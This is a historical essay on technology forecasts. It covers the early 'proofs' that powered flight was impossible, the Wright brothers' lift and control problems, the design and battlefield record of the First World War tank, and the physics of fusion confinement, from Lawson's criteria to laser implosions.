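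### Two proofs that flight was impossible

Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, argued in *The Problem of a Flying Machine* (1888) that the limits on birds also apply to machines. His argument had three steps:

1. No animal much heavier than fifty pounds can fly, and nature has tried as hard as it can to pass that limit.
2. An animal's body is a better machine for the purpose than anything people can hope to build, so a flying machine cannot be heavier than that either.
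3. A machine with its engine, fuel and operator must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.

The second premise soon failed. Chanute estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight. The lightest steam engines of 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but by 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8. Le Conte was right about the engines of 1888, but he had assumed their limits were permanent. The first premise was doubtful too, since the extinct bird *Argentavis* probably weighed about 150 pounds.

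Simon Newcomb, the most famous American astronomer of his time, made a more mathematical case in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). Making a flying machine *s* times as large in every dimension multiplies its weight by *s*³ but its wing area by only *s*², so each square foot of wing has to carry *s* times as much. Doubling the dimensions, for example, makes the machine eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

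The arithmetic is correct, and the Wrights saw the effect as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and were astonished that the bigger ones flew worse. But the argument assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry its load by flying √*s* times as fast, which for double the size is 41% faster. It then needs *s*³ × √*s* times the power, or about 11 times. Newcomb thought that an engine of double the size would deliver between four and eight times the power, so each doubling leaves the engine less able to supply the power needed. This can show that a limit exists, but finding the limit requires a measured starting point. Newcomb used an imaginary clockwork toy, although in 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an uncrewed steam-powered model weighing about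 25 pounds for more than half a mile.

Newcomb dealt with speed in a second essay, published in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903 and later in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He accepted that a plane surface could bear any weight if it moved fast enough, but he argued that the machine could not stop safely. Travelling at "several hundred feet per second", it would lose its support as it slowed and fall as "a dead mass". Any engine failure would be fatal for the same reason. This argument and the one about size are stronger together, because a large machine would have to fly fast and so, by his reasoning, could not land.

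The error here was numerical. The Wrights' machine flew at about 45 feet per second because it had far more wing than the ten-foot-square plane in Newcomb's example. It could also glide without an engine, as Cayley's machine had in 1809, when it came down a hill at an angle of about 18 degrees.

Newcomb was also wrong about materials. He wrote in 1901 that a man-carrying machine would need some new metal or new force. His example was a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or half a pound per square foot. In 1810, Cayley had described a wing of cloth stretched over braced poles that weighed a fifth of a pound per square foot. Newcomb was thinking of a solid plate, but a wing could get its stiffness from bracing.

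Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could avoid the scaling law by changing the model. Newcomb agreed that the law applied only to machines of the same shape. That concession should have led him to drop his conclusion, since an inventor needs only one design that works, as *Technology Forecasting* points out. He still claimed to have demonstrated, as completely as anyone can demonstrate a physical fact, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. The Wrights flew eight weeks later. In October 1908, a New Zealand newspaper reported in *The Limits of Flight* that Newcomb still doubted the flying machine's prospects. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his claim to rebut it after Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911.

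### Why the gliders lifted so little

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, took up the subject seriously after the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal lost control and died in 1896. Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for technical papers on 30 May 1899, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*. The brothers flew a five-foot kite that year and a full-sized glider in 1900. They sized their wings with an equation that, as NASA explains, was standard at the time:

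*L* = *k* *V*² *A* *c*

*L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the speed through the air in miles per hour, and *A* the wing area in square feet. The pressure coefficient *k* is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a one-square-foot flat plate perpendicular to the wind. The lift coefficient *c* is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on such a plate with the same area as the wing. It depends on the wing's shape and angle. For *k* they used 0.005, a value that went back to the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. For *c* they used Lilienthal's measurements.

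The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15 mph wind with the wings at 5 degrees, but the glider could barely lift its own 100 pounds in that wind, even at a much steeper angle.

The brothers tested the tables by mounting a curved wing section and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel that could turn freely in the wind. If the published figures were right, the forces on the two would cancel out and the wheel would stay still. It turned, so either Lilienthal's table or Smeaton's coefficient had to be wrong, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, but the device was too crude to show by how much. From their glider measurements, the brothers calculated that Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, was about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326.

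This correction is the best-known part of the story, but it explains less than half of the missing lift. In *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider* (2002), Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues tested a full-sized replica in a wind tunnel, and their measurements make it possible to separate the two errors. The replica has 285 square feet of wing, so the Wrights' design figures imply a lift coefficient of 250 ÷ (0.005 × 15² × 285), or about 0.78. The measured coefficient at 5 degrees, converted to the same units, is only about 0.22.

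| Pressure coefficient | Lift coefficient | Lift at 15 mph and 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (Smeaton) | 0.78 (design) | 250 lb |
| 0.0033 (the Wrights) | 0.78 (design) | 165 lb |
| 0.0033 (the Wrights) | 0.22 (replica) | 47 lb |

The old pressure coefficient exaggerated the lift by a factor of 1.5, and the lift coefficient exaggerated it by a factor of about 3.5. The second figure is probably too high, because the replica had the flatter wing the brothers adopted partway through the 1901 season, and air leaked through its fabric. NASA puts the glider's real lift at a third of the prediction, which would make the second error a factor of two, still larger than the first.

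NASA notes that Lilienthal's table was correct for his own short wings with curved outlines but didn't apply to the Wrights' long, thin rectangular ones. The error in Smeaton's coefficient was harder to excuse, because the measurements Cayley published in 1809 give a value of about 0.0039, much closer to the truth than the figure most designers were still using 90 years later.

By the end of 1901 the Wright brothers had stopped trusting the literature. They recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that "truth and error were everywhere so intimately mixed as to be undistinguishable." They built a wind tunnel with a balance that compared each model wing directly with a flat plate, and measured nearly fifty shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. They designed their 1902 glider from the resulting tables, and it made nearly a thousand flights, some of more than 600 feet. The tables also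 helped them design propellers, which they treated as wings travelling in a spiral. The propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

### Control in three directions

An aeroplane can pitch its nose up or down, roll from side to side, or yaw left or right. Gusts disturb all three rotations, and the pilot has to control them.

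Cayley's dihedral corrects a roll by itself, and nearly every prominent design before the Wrights' used it. The brothers decided that it worked only in calm air. In a wind, the same forces that restored balance would upset it, because a gust from the side pushes up the nearer wing. They therefore built a machine that would not right itself, so the pilot had to balance it.

Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by swinging his body. The Wrights rejected this method with an in-principle argument. A pilot's weight and reach are fixed, but the force of a gust grows with the wing area and the wind speed, so shifting weight fails for large machines. If the pilot instead twists the wings, so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle than the other, the correcting force comes from the wind and grows at the same rate as the disturbance. The reasoning was sound, and airliners still roll by changing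 the lift on each wing, although they use hinged flaps instead of twisting the wings.

The design still had a fault that nobody had predicted. Twisting a wing to a steeper angle increases its drag as well as its lift. In free flight, that wing slowed down, lost more lift than it had gained, and dropped, so the glider turned the wrong way. The brothers hadn't seen this while flying the machine as a kite, because the ropes held it straight. Kochersberger and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations based on their replica. The brothers first added a fixed vertical fin, which made the glider more dangerous. They solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the wing twisting and held the nose straight. With a horizontal rudder in front for pitch, the pilot could now control all three rotations.

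The early arguments barely addressed control. Le Conte's concerned weight and muscle. Newcomb noted that a flying machine, unlike a bird, has no brain, but he treated the pilot mainly as 150 pounds of dead weight. Langley came closer in *The Langley Aerodrome*, where he suspected that flight needed an almost instinctive adjustment from moment to moment that even an intelligent steersman could hardly supply.

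Chanute was the main exception. In 1894 he divided flight into ten problems, including the motor, the wing surface, starting and landing. He thought that each could probably be solved in more than one way, but that a machine had to combine solutions to all ten. This is the structure of steps and routes described earlier. He judged balance the most important problem at that point, because almost every practical failure had come from losing it, and he advised learning it in gliders before adding an engine. His forecast was unusually good, though he hoped balance could be made automatic.

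Even the Wrights misjudged which problems remained. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture from September 1901, Wilbur divided the difficulties into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and considered the first two partly solved. Tests that autumn showed how poor the wing data were. Wing design therefore remained unsolved too, but control was the problem that better tables and engines could not fix. The brothers learned to control an aircraft with kites and gliders before risking a powered machine, an approach that some AI alignment researchers now take as a model.

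### The Aerodrome and the Flyer

Langley had a much better engine than the Wrights. His assistant, Charles Manly, developed one that produced about 52 horsepower, while theirs produced about 12. With $50,000 from the War Department, Langley enlarged his successful models into the Aerodrome, which had two pairs of wings, one behind the other. But its frame was weak, it relied on dihedral for balance in roll, and Manly, its pilot, had never flown a glider. On 7 October 1903, a catapult launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac with Manly aboard, and it dropped into the river. On 8 December, its rear collapsed during the launch and it fell in again.

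In the *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (1911), Langley and Manly blamed the launching gear for the Aerodrome's failure. If they were right, the machine never got far enough to test its controls, so its failure is weaker evidence about control than people often suppose. It does show that ample power was not enough. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss got the Aerodrome off the water for short flights, and the Smithsonian declared that it had been capable of flight all along. But Curtiss had altered the wings, bracing and other parts, so his flights showed only that a modified version could fly. In 1942 the Smithsonian published a list of the changes and withdrew its claim.

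On 17 December 1903, nine days after the Aerodrome's second crash, the Wrights made four flights at Kill Devil Hills, North Carolina. Orville flew first and covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. The next two flights covered about 175 and 200 feet, and on the fourth Wilbur flew 852 feet in 59 seconds. Orville's telegram home, which opens NASA's historical chapter *The Achievement of Flight*, reported a wind of 21 miles an hour and an average airspeed of 31 miles an hour. The difference, 10 miles an hour, is about the fourth flight's average speed over the ground. Soon after that flight, a gust rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

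These flights were nearly straight, and turning brought a new problem. Wright and Wright reported that in 1904 the machine sometimes rolled over sideways while circling, whatever the pilot did. In 1905 it flew into a thorn tree. A banked wing has to turn the machine as well as hold it up, so it needs more speed than in level flight, and the brothers found they were letting the speed fall too low. They solved this by lowering the nose a little. On 5 October 1905, Wilbur circled a field near Dayton for 24 miles and landed when the fuel ran out.

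## The tank: an early idea, a deciding detail and a disputed use

Several people described the tank fairly accurately years before anyone built one. They claimed that some kind of armoured vehicle could cross trenches and barbed wire under fire if it spread its weight over enough ground. Soft ground gives way under too much pressure, and spreading the weight over a larger area lowers the pressure, so a machine too heavy for ordinary wheels might travel on something longer and wider. The claim was right, but it didn't specify what should replace the wheels, and the British tried about half a dozen solutions before one worked.

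### Wells, Burstyn and de Mole

In *The Land Ironclads* (1903), the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a war that had stalled in trenches until fourteen armoured machines broke the line in a morning. They ran on pedrails, wheels with broad feet around the rim, which the engineer Bramah Diplock had recently invented. One soldier keeps shouting that the machines can't cross a trench, even as one does. Wells thought they would defeat anything "but rivers, precipices, and guns".

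Wells's design was far too heavy to work. The machines were at least 80 feet long, with sides ten feet high and a skirt of twelve-inch iron plate. Two such sides would contain 1,600 cubic feet of iron and weigh about 340 tons, or twelve times as much as the whole of the first real tank. Keller and Miller, in *Commanding the Land Ironclads*, also conclude that the machines would not have worked, and note that British engineers gave up on a pedrail vehicle in 1915 because of its weight. Wells had doubts in 1901, when he pictured "iron tortoises gallantly rushed by hidden men".

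Gunther Burstyn, an Austrian army railway officer, proposed a much more practical machine in 1911. It had tracks, armour, a gun in a rotating turret, and hinged arms at both ends to help it cross trenches. The Austrian War Office turned it down that December, according to a 1933 newspaper report, *Invention of the Tank*. Museumsfernsehen's *The Burstyn Tank* reports that the military authorities saw it as a technical toy.

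In 1912, Lancelot de Mole, an Australian draughtsman, sent the British War Office sketches of a tracked armoured vehicle that would steer by bending its tracks left or right. Wright (2008), in *The Design Was Not Passed On*, recounts that the War Office returned some of the sketches in 1913 and told him it was no longer experimenting with "chain rails".

These refusals were more reasonable than they look now. Blasi (2014) explains in *Automobile Industry (Austria-Hungary)* that the empire's motor industry developed very slowly by European standards, and Angetter and Angetter (2008) add in *Gunther Burstyn (1879-1945)* that the state was short of money. De Mole's plans left out the engine and the weapons, so nobody could have told from them whether the complete machine would move. No army yet faced an unbroken line of trenches. But Tanks Encyclopedia's *WW1 Austro-Hungarian Armor* is more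 critical of the Austrians, who had also rejected an armoured car for dubious reasons. It was sensible not to equip an army with an untested machine, but the armies could have cheaply tested whether a tractor could cross a ditch.

The War Office's refusal after the war began is harder to defend. Ernest Swinton, a British officer, proposed armoured tracked vehicles in 1914, and the War Office's experts replied that the war would be over before anyone could design and manufacture them. Tanks went into battle about two years later, and the war lasted another two years after that.

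### The designs that failed

Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, made a very confident version of the class claim in a letter to the prime minister in January 1915. Albert Stern, a banker who became secretary of the committee that developed the tank, reproduces the letter in his memoir, *Tanks 1914-1918* (1919). Churchill thought it would be "quite easy in a short time" to fit steam tractors with bullet-proof shelters. He said caterpillar tracks would take them over trenches, and forty or fifty of them could advance "quite certainly" into the enemy's lines. He was wrong about how easy it would be, but he had a good argument for trying, because a failed experiment would waste only a fairly small sum of money. He also wanted infantry shields. He asked, "What does it matter which is the best pattern?" and wanted the army to make many patterns and try them.

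The Admiralty set up the Landship Committee on 24 February 1915 under Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the navy's chief ship designer. Its first two designs failed.

One design, sketched by naval air officers, was a 300-ton machine on three wheels, each 40 feet across. In March the committee ordered six smaller machines with 16-foot wheels, but cancelled them in June because they would have been too easy to hit.

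The other was a pedrail machine by Colonel R. E. Crompton, an experienced engineer, which was meant to carry fifty soldiers. It was 40 feet long, and after a visit to France the designers realised that it couldn't get round the corners in the villages behind the front. Crompton cut it in half and joined the halves with a hinge. German bullets were also more powerful than expected, so the armour had to be thickened from 8 to 12 millimetres. A one-ton pedrail had impressed Churchill in February, but the system had not been developed for a vehicle this big. In July the committee abandoned the pedrail design as too heavy. Crompton then drew a version with ordinary tracks and rotating turrets. World of Tanks' *Centenary of Tanks* calls its joint the weak link, and the committee dropped that version too.

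William Tritton, who ran the agricultural machinery firm Foster's in Lincoln, built a wheeled tractor that carried its own bridge. It lowered girders into a trench, drove over them, dragged them clear and reversed to pick them up. This procedure was far too cumbersome under fire. The Killen-Strait, a small American tracked tractor, cut barbed wire at a demonstration on 30 June but was too small for wide trenches. According to Stern, nearly every expert on traction thought the problem could not be solved, and the committee's own engineers almost gave up.

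At the end of July the committee told Tritton to build a machine on nine-foot tracks bought from the Bullock company in Chicago. The first trial over trenches, on 19 September, pleased the observers. But the tracks sagged when they hung over a gap and did not seat properly afterwards. The machine also could not cross a trench wider than four feet.

### Why the track decided the matter

A simple calculation explains the four-foot limit. A rigid vehicle starts to tip into a trench when its centre of gravity passes the near edge, so its nose must have reached the far side by then. If the centre of gravity is midway along the tracks, the vehicle can cross a trench about half as wide as its tracks are long. With nine-foot tracks, the limit is four and a half feet, and a little less in practice.

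In August the War Office had asked for a machine that could cross a five-foot trench and climb a parapet four and a half feet high. The parapet was the harder demand. When a wheel of radius *R* meets a step of height *h*, the slope of its rim at the top edge of the step is the angle *θ* given by

cos *θ* = 1 − *h*/*R*

The wheel has to climb as if it were on a slope of that angle:

| Wheel diameter | Slope at a 4.5-foot parapet |
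|---|---|
| 16 feet | 64° |
| 30 feet | 46° |
| 40 feet | 39° |
| 60 feet | 32° |

Tritton and Walter Wilson, a naval lieutenant and motor engineer, decided they would need a 60-foot wheel. A wheel that size would be impractical on a battlefield, but the vehicle needed only the part of the rim that touched the ground. Wilson ran the tracks all the way round a lozenge-shaped hull whose underside roughly followed the wheel's curve.

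This shape required a long track that would stay in place, and commercial tracks did not. The engineers tried belting made of balata, a rubber-like material, but it failed on the test bench. On 22 September Stern received a telegram from Lincoln that reported the failure and announced a new track by Tritton, "Light in weight but very strong". Tritton had made it from pressed steel plates, with guides on the inner side that held it to the frame even when it hung over a trench.

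The prototype, called Mother, was finished on 26 January 1916, a little over a year after Churchill's letter. It weighed 28 tons and had a 105-horsepower engine and a top speed of four miles an hour. By the half-length rule, a hull of its length, about 26 feet, can cross a trench up to 13 feet wide, though Mother's upturned ends reduce that limit. On 2 February Lord Kitchener, the war minister, asked to see it cross a trench more than nine feet wide, which it had never attempted. It succeeded, and the army ordered a hundred tanks.

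Even Mother's designers were wrong about one detail, the pair of wheels they put at the back for steering and balance. Crews that lost these wheels to shellfire hardly missed them, according to The Tank Museum's *The Tritton Collection*, and later models had no such wheels.

Inventors in Russia and France tested other machines of this class in 1915. The Tsar Tank, designed by Nikolai Lebedenko, had two front wheels about 30 feet across and a small roller behind, much like the three-wheeled machine that the British naval officers had sketched. Its big wheels coped with obstacles, but too much weight rested on the roller, which sank into soft ground and left the machine stuck. Louis Boirault's machine rolled inside a loop of six huge hinged frames, in effect a track with only six links. It could flatten wire and cross trenches, but it moved at less than walking pace and could barely steer.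 Control was also a problem for aircraft, and most early writers on flight had neglected it.

Anyone who saw only those two trials, or only the British ones before September, could easily have concluded that the class claim was false. But Tritton's track was not the only possible solution. The French later built the Schneider, their first tank to see battle, around a commercial American track made by Holt. The track worked, but the Schneider was much shorter than Mother and worse at crossing wide trenches.

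### Who had a workable idea?

After the war the British government had to decide who had invented the tank. A committee under Lord Moulton had recommended awards, but Hansard (1919) records that in March 1919 the government was referring its recommendations to the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors. The commission began hearing the claims in October. According to the Tank Museum, claimants had to argue over who had been first with each part of a joint and sometimes confused effort. Tritton and Wilson became thoroughly sick of the process.

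They shared £15,000 of the £18,000 awarded, The Spectator (1919) reported. Swinton and d'Eyncourt received £1,000 each. Robert Macfie and Albert Nesfield, who had quarrelled over which of them had invented a tracked vehicle that never got beyond models, received £500 each. The commission credited Churchill's "receptivity, courage, and driving force" with turning the general idea into a practical machine. It mentioned Crompton but awarded him nothing, because it would not pay servants of the Crown for doing their assigned duties well.

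The commissioners called de Mole's design a brilliant invention that in some respects surpassed the tank the army had used. They gave him no award because claimants had to show that their work had led to the government's machine, and the British authorities had never passed his plans to the Landship Committee. He received £965 for his expenses.

The commissioners' praise for de Mole was partly hindsight, because by 1919 they knew that tracked armoured vehicles worked. Wright thinks that de Mole's vehicle would have been more manoeuvrable than the early British tanks, but nobody built one at full size. De Mole did have a fine one-eighth scale model, but the scaling law that Newcomb applied to flying machines also holds for tanks, so each square inch of track on a full-sized copy would carry eight times the load. The pedrail had failed in this way, working at one ton but not at the size the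 committee needed. De Mole was right that tracked armoured vehicles could work, but his claim for his own design remains untested.

### Flers, Cambrai and Amiens

The use claim was that tanks would get infantry through fortified trenches at a bearable cost. The three best-known British tank attacks give a mixed answer:

| Attack | Fighting tanks | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Flers, 15 September 1916 | 49 | 32 reached the start line; 9 of these led the infantry forward |
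| Cambrai, 20 November 1917 | 378 | 179 were out of action by the end of the first day |
| Amiens, 8 August 1918 | about 414 | about 145 were fit to fight the next day, and 6 on 12 August |

Counts of the tanks that fought at Flers vary, probably partly because writers define taking part differently. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that 31 tanks crossed the German lines, while Wright reports that only 11 of about 47 went into battle. On any of these counts, many tanks failed before the Germans could do much about them. Of the 32 at the start line, nine broke down and five got stuck.

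The French had a worse beginning. On 16 April 1917 they sent 132 Schneider tanks into action at Berry-au-Bac and lost 76 for little gain. The terrain was difficult, the planning was poor, and the designers had put the fuel tanks at the front.

Cambrai was the first strong evidence for the use claim. Armies normally cut barbed wire with days of shelling, which warned the defenders. Tanks could crush the wire instead, so the British attacked without a long bombardment and surprised the Germans. They pushed eight kilometres into German-held territory with a fraction of the usual casualties. But by nightfall 179 of the fighting tanks, nearly half, were out of action, 114 of them because they had broken down or got stuck. The British also had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap, and ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and retook much of the ground.

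At Amiens the attackers advanced up to eight miles on the first day, but tanks were only part of the reason. British gunners had located most of the German batteries beforehand, and the infantry and aircraft were much better at working with tanks than in 1916. The advance slowed as the tanks dropped out. They lasted only a few days in action, which was too short to pursue an army after breaking its line.

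German soldiers also adapted. They dug wider trenches, which exploited the half-length rule. In response, the British carried bundles of brushwood at Cambrai to drop into the trenches, and later built a tank six feet longer. The Germans issued armour-piercing bullets, the British thickened the armour, and in 1918 the Germans introduced a large-calibre anti-tank rifle. They also laid mines.

Field guns were the greatest danger to tanks. At Flesquières, on the first day of Cambrai, German gunners trained to hit moving vehicles knocked out a few dozen tanks as they came over a ridge. Wells had already listed guns among the things that could stop his ironclads, and the naval officers who sketched the three-wheeled landship had warned that artillery and mines could destroy it. In February 1916 the War Office asked for a tank that could withstand field-gun fire, but no British tank of the war could.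 Churchill had hoped to avoid the problem by attacking at night, when he thought artillery would have little effect.

Historians still disagree about how much tanks mattered. J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer in the Tank Corps, called the tank "a machine destined to revolutionise the science of war" in *Tanks in the Great War* (1920). The account in 1914-1918-online credits the tank with only small tactical gains and concludes that it was "not the decisive factor" in the war. Keller and Miller cite the historian Richard Holmes, who took a middle position. He thought tanks were more effective than some historians suppose and could always break through a trench system, often with heavy losses, but that they did not win the war. Keller and Miller add that the prospect of huge American tank fleets in 1919 probably helped persuade Germany to seek an armistice.

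Holmes's view fits the numbers best, though "always" is too strong for 1916 and for Berry-au-Bac. By 1918 tanks had proved useful for breaking into a trench system, but they had not brought the rapid, decisive victory that Wells had imagined.

Tanks' success in later wars depended on how well equipped and prepared the defenders were. In Libya in 1940–41, a small force of British Matilda tanks wrecked an Italian army that had no effective anti-tank guns. Keller and Miller consider this the closest any campaign came to Wells's story. At Kursk in July 1943, well-prepared and more numerous Soviet forces withstood a huge German tank offensive for nine days before Hitler called it off.

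## Fusion power: a correct energy balance and plasma that escaped

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, worked out the criteria for fusion fuel that now bear his name. Physicists still use his calculation, but 71 years later nobody has built a fusion power station, largely because hot fuel escaped from machines much faster than the first designers had hoped.

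### Lawson's power balance

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. The easiest reaction uses deuterium (D) and tritium (T), two heavy forms of hydrogen:

D + T → helium nucleus (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit of energy used for single particles. The two nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at high speed, so the fuel must be very hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. Physicists give its temperature in keV, and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

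The neutron has no charge and flies out of the plasma, so a power station would have to catch it outside and use its heat. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, is charged and can stay behind to heat the fuel. If alpha heating replaces all the heat the plasma loses, the plasma needs no outside heating, a condition called ignition. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, follow Lawson's reasoning and extend it to include heat that leaks out. In outline:

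1. A cubic metre contains *n* nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. They react (*n*²/4)⟨σv⟩ times a second, where ⟨σv⟩ is a measured reaction rate that depends only on temperature.
2. Each reaction leaves an energy *E*α in the plasma, so alpha heating supplies (*n*²/4)⟨σv⟩*E*α.
3. The nuclei and electrons together hold a heat energy of 3*nT*.
4. If that much energy leaks out in a time τ, the confinement time, the plasma loses 3*nT*/τ per second.

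Heating has to match the loss, which gives

*n*τ ≥ 12*T* / (⟨σv⟩*E*α)

At 15 keV, ⟨σv⟩ is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² m³/s and *E*α is 3,500 keV, so *n*τ must be at least 180 ÷ (9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹), or 1.9 × 10²⁰ s/m³. The plasma also loses energy as X-rays, which raises the minimum to about 2 × 10²⁰ s/m³. Below 4.3 keV, the X-rays remove more energy than the alpha particles supply, whatever the density, so the fuel cannot ignite however well a machine confines it.

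A designer can trade density (*n*) against confinement time (τ). A magnetic machine might hold 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times thinner than air, for two seconds. A laser might compress the fuel to 1,000 grams per cubic centimetre, where a picosecond is enough. Temperature can't be traded in the same way, so Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, prefer the plural "criteria". The calculation also helps in choosing a fuel. Deuterium alone needs about nine times the *n*τ of deuterium–tritium and four times the temperature, even if it burns the products of its own reactions.

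Lawson required less than ignition. He assumed that a plant could turn a third of its heat into useful energy. An energy gain, or *Q*, of 2 would then be just enough for the plant to power its own heating. Each unit of heating would add two units of fusion energy, and a third of the resulting three units would replace the one used for heating.

None of this shows that any machine can reach the required values. In 1955 nobody could calculate τ for a machine of useful size, whereas Tsiolkovsky could estimate his exhaust speed from the known heat of burning hydrogen.

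### How fast the plasma should have leaked

A charged particle in a magnetic field circles around a field line and moves across the field only when it collides with another particle. Each collision shifts it by about the radius of its circle, *r*. If it collides ν times a second, it wanders outward at a rate *D* ≈ *r*²ν. The radius is inversely proportional to the field strength *B*, so *D* falls as 1/*B*², and doubling the field holds the plasma four times as long. Hotter particles also collide less often, so heating the plasma should help. This is called classical diffusion, and early designers hoped their machines would follow it.

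The American physicist David Bohm had reached a much gloomier formula in the 1940s, from experiments on electric arcs that formed part of the wartime work on separating uranium with electromagnets:

*D* = *kT* / (16*eB*)

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *e* is the charge of an electron. With *T* in electronvolts and *B* in tesla, this is *T*/(16*B*) square metres per second. Under this formula, doubling the field only doubles the confinement time, and heating the plasma makes it escape faster.

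Bohm's formula gives a diffusion rate *D* of 15,000 ÷ 80, or about 190 m²/s, for a plasma at 15 keV in a field of 5 tesla. Plasma in a tube of radius *a* escapes in roughly *a*²/(5.8*D*), which is 0.9 milliseconds for a radius of one metre. At 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, Lawson's condition requires the plasma to be confined for two seconds, more than 2,000 times as long. That would take a tube with a radius of about 47 metres. The classical formula gives a diffusion rate millions of times lower for the same plasma.

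Frisch and Peierls's argument for the bomb held despite a 77-fold error, but the plausible values for plasma loss covered a vastly wider range, from losses low enough for a small, cheap reactor to losses that would make a reactor impossible. Peierls pointed out several problems with a ring-shaped reactor that George Thomson and Moses Blackman, of Imperial College London, tried to patent in 1946. British officials then repeatedly refused Thomson money for experiments because the theory of plasma diffusion was so poorly developed, even though experiments were the best way to improve it.

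In 1951 Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton, invented the stellarator, which confines plasma with external magnets. His first small model worked in 1953, but larger ones lost plasma far faster than he had predicted. By the mid-1960s he was convinced that the losses matched Bohm's formula, which would have ruled out a practical reactor. His calculation was correct for a calm plasma in which only collisions move the particles, but real plasmas are turbulent, and waves and eddies carry particles and heat outward in bulk.

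### ZETA and T-3

Harwell started ZETA, then one of the largest fusion machines, in 1957. It drove a large current through a ring of deuterium gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the plasma inward. The machine produced about as many neutrons as physicists expected from fusion at five million degrees. Harwell announced the result in January 1958, and its director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in a hot plasma.

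Basil Rose and his colleagues at Harwell then measured the neutrons' energies. A uniformly hot plasma emits neutrons with the same average energy in every direction, but ZETA's neutrons had more energy in one direction along the current than in the opposite direction. Electric fields in the unstable plasma had accelerated some deuterium nuclei into others. Nuclei had fused, but the number that fused was a poor guide to the plasma's temperature. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

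Ten years later, Western physicists were wary when Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, reported results from T-3, a tokamak in Moscow. A tokamak also drives a current through a ring of plasma, but adds a much stronger magnetic field along the ring to keep the plasma stable. Artsimovich reported electrons at about ten million degrees and a confinement time more than ten times as long as Bohm's formula predicted. In 1969 a British team brought its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured how the electrons scattered the light, and found temperatures of up to 1 keV (about 12 million degrees). Princeton soon converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak.

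Bohm's formula described most of the machines physicists had tried, and some physicists treated it as a limit on every machine. Stellarators later improved too, and Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator with carefully shaped magnets, holds plasma far longer than the formula predicts.

Plasma leaks from tokamaks more slowly than Bohm's formula predicts but faster than the classical formula does. Designers therefore measure the confinement time in many machines of different sizes, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate. Theory has often come after the measurements. In 1982 physicists found that a tokamak plasma with enough heating suddenly switches to a state that holds its energy better, called H-mode. According to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), nobody could reliably calculate how much heating the switch requires until a Swiss team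 published a model in 2026.

### A thousand joules

Laser fusion avoids the leak by fusing the fuel before it has time to escape. Lasers heat the surface of a small fuel pellet, the surface blows off, and the recoil drives the rest inward. The fuel's own inertia then holds it together briefly.

The case for small lasers is that compressing the fuel reduces how much of it must be heated. A sphere of radius *R* takes a time proportional to *R* to fly apart, so *n*τ grows with density times radius, ρ*R*. The fuel's mass is proportional to ρ*R*³, which equals (ρ*R*)³/ρ². For a given ρ*R*, making the fuel ten times denser therefore reduces its mass, and the energy needed to heat it, by a factor of 100.

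*Laser Implosion of DT to Densities > 1000 g/cm³* (Nuckolls, Wood and colleagues, 1972) extended this reasoning to densities about 5,000 times that of the liquid fuel. After hundreds of computer calculations at the Livermore laboratory in California, Nuckolls and colleagues concluded that less than 1 kilojoule of laser light might be enough to release an equal amount of fusion energy, "if optimally employed". When Livermore first passed that point in 2022, its laser delivered about 2,000 kilojoules. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said that John Nuckolls had been working with a pencil and one-dimensional simulations. These track only the distance from the centre, so the simulated pellet stays perfectly round. In a real implosion, small ripples grow as the hot, low-density gas pushes on the dense shell. Nuckolls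 and colleagues knew about this instability but expected a fast enough implosion to suppress it.

The comparison is a little unfair to Nuckolls and colleagues, who planned to shine the lasers directly on the pellet. Livermore puts the pellet inside a small metal can and uses the lasers to fill the can with X-rays, which squeeze the pellet more evenly but waste energy. Nuckolls and colleagues expected 5–10% of the absorbed energy to end up in the fuel, whereas Wurzel and Hsu estimate that about 0.6% reaches the hot centre with X-rays. That accounts for a factor of roughly ten in the shortfall. Most of the remaining factor of more than a hundred is probably due to imperfect implosions. Direct illumination has not matched the estimate either, since the best published gain by that method is 0.02.

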